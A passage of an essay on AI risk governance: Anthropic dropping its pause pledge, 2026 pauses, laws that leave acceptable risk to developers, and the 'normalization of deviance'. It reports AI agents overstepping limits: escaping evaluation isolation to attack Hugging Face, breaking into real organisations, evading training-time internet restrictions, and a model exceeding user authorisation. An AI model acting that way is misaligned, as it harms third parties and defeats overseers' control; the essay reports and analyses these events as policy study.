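Plans could, more subtly, have made the pledge less embarrassing to drop. If respected researchers routinely assume that companies will race, fewer people will be outraged when a company admits it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) includes a comment from Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who had read an early draft. He thought Anthropic believed it had to move its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI capabilities.

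Both reactions suggest that some experts now expect less of AI companies than the companies once promised. I don't see evidence that they learned this from harm-reduction plans rather than from watching the companies. The change also caused some embarrassment, since Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments.

They are more worried that other companies will copy Anthropic. Many of those companies modelled their frameworks on its policy, and a company that wants to weaken its own promises can now say that the industry's most safety-conscious member found such promises unrealistic. A looser standard seems more likely to spread this way than through a researcher's estimate of residual risk.

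As MIRI's critics had asked, the policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small. These reports are the obvious place to look for any future use of a plan's risk estimate. If Anthropic ever wrote that its models posed a 10% risk of takeover and cited Plan A to explain why it was continuing, halt advocates would have nearly all the evidence they need.

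### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work for safety reasons. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy didn't require it. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

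In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during an evaluation, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools.

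A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

These pauses count somewhat against the idea that AI companies have come to regard a high risk of takeover as normal. An executive who was comfortable with a 15% chance of takeover would have little safety reason to hold back a valuable product because it sometimes exceeded its instructions. But companies also worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers, and a model that attacks strangers is bad for business even if it poses no risk of takeover. The companies were responding to things that had already gone wrong, so the pauses don't show what probability of takeover they would accept in advance.

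The pauses also show why the same tests should apply to influence in either direction. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter that called for a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it within hours. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter.

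If a company had loosened its standard a few weeks after its leaders signed a harm-reduction plan, halt advocates would probably take this as proof that such plans loosen standards. But there is another strong explanation for the pause besides the letter, because both companies had just discovered that their models had attacked real organisations. Roon seems to have recognised this, since he added that next time the companies should pause "before there's any absurd loss of control events". The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, but it probably wouldn't have produced one without the attacks.

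### Who sets the limit in law

The European Union, California and New York have asked developers to explain how they manage the risk, instead of setting a maximum risk themselves.

| Rules | What a large developer must do | Who chooses the acceptable level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Define and justify criteria for accepting each serious risk, then proceed only if the model meets them | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
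| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that explains its thresholds for catastrophic risk | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | The developer |

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers loss of control over AI as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that signs promises not to proceed if it judges a risk unacceptable, but it drafts the criteria for that judgement itself. The AI Office can challenge criteria that look too lenient.

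California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition specifies how severe the outcome must be, but not how likely it may be. A developer could comply with the law by clearly explaining how it assesses a risk, even if most Californians would find that risk unacceptable.

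New York came closer to setting a limit. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, but a 15% chance of takeover would presumably have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, which has no such ban.

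Hochul said she wanted a common benchmark with California, and technology companies had lobbied hard against the original bill. Those two facts are enough to explain why this standard also seems to have become looser. The change happened in the same year as Hobbhahn's and Greenblatt's plans, but the explanation doesn't require any influence from safety researchers.

None of these rules sets a maximum acceptable probability of takeover, in double digits or otherwise. So the second premise, taken literally, has not come true for these governments. Halt advocates can still worry that a developer will cite a respected researcher's plan as cover when it has to justify its own criteria.

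### Khlaaf and Myers West on missing limits

Khlaaf and Myers West think the lack of public limits has already done harm. They argue that without these limits, AI companies and AI safety organisations have promoted their own standards, which are looser than those for other dangerous technologies. The companies and organisations justify the looser standards by pointing to an arms race with China and the danger of human extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military AI, where they fear that unreliable systems will endanger soldiers and civilians.

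They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the formal study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and let the public and its representatives decide whether to accept it. He saw experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy.

By Starr's rule, Kokotajlo does nothing wrong when he estimates a 15% risk under Plan A, and he can recommend the plan as long as somebody else decides. Anthropic is in a weaker position because, under its policy, its chief executive and another senior employee normally make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. Anthropic says that outside bodies would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, but no such body has that power yet.

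Starr also proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, which he thought was similar to the risks people accept in daily life. If "total catastrophe" in Kokotajlo's estimate meant that everybody died, a person would have to live at Starr's limit for about 1,600 years to build up the same 15% chance of death. Even the 1% that Shlegeris suggested as a target would take a century to build up at that limit. The comparison favors AI, because Starr's figure is for each individual, and regulators often apply stricter standards to accidents that could kill many people at once.

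The evidence supports some parts of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument better than others. They are right that public limits are missing, as the laws in Europe, California and New York show, and that competition pushes companies, which fill the gap, towards looser promises. They made the argument in 2025, so Anthropic's decision in February 2026 counts in its favour. Myers West told a reporter that the pledge to stop had been core to Anthropic's safety effort, in remarks the AI Now Institute later shared.

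Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that talk of extinction loosens standards is harder to support. MIRI talks about extinction constantly and wants a far stricter limit than any company does. People can treat the same danger as a reason to stop or as a reason to build advanced AI before China does, so something else must determine which conclusion they draw. For companies, commercial pressure is the obvious candidate. Some of Khlaaf and Myers West's other examples concern different problems. The American government's attempt to replace civil servants' expertise with AI, for instance, may well be reckless, but it doesn't show that anybody has accepted a higher probability of disaster.

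Halt advocates therefore can't simply adopt the argument. Khlaaf and Myers West call existential risks "speculative" and think that attention to them has distorted safety work. They would presumably give little weight to Kokotajlo's 15% estimate and object to MIRI's warnings for the same reason. But they share MIRI's view that AI developers shouldn't decide how much danger everybody else has to live with.

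### Failures that people survive

A standard can also loosen without anyone publishing or adopting a new one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. According to the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated, concluded that the rings still had a sufficient margin of safety and let the next shuttle fly. Later flights caused more damage, and each time the engineers and managers expanded what they considered normal to include it. On a very cold morning in 1986, the rings failed. Vaughan found that the people responsible had mostly followed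 NASA's rules and hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Their mistake is easy to make because surviving feels like evidence of safety. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, after 24 successes. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. At that rate, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is about 70%, so the successes couldn't show that the shuttle was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped investigate the accident, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

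Someone reading a harm-reduction plan is in a different position from the shuttle engineers. Nobody has carried out Plan A several times without disaster, so a minister who reads about a 15% risk has no run of successes to reassure her. She also sees the whole risk at once, whereas the engineers accepted a series of small departures from the design, each slightly worse than the last. They might have been appalled if somebody had asked them at the start to approve a one-in-68 chance of killing the crew. Stating the risk as a number could interrupt this kind of drift, if the risk is estimated honestly. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100.

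Vaughan's account fits how AI companies respond to incidents better than it fits the effect of reading harm-reduction plans. The companies' models have now broken into real organisations several times without causing a catastrophe. Each time, the companies investigated, added safeguards and resumed at least some of the work, which is roughly what NASA did with the damaged rings. Pausing was much better than ignoring the incidents. But if every escape leads to a short pause and then to a more capable model, employees could come to see escapes as a routine part of training, even if they never read a plan that leaves a 15% risk.

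One protection is to decide before the next incident what would be bad enough to justify stopping, so that nobody can adjust the limit afterwards to fit the damage. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was a rough attempt at this.
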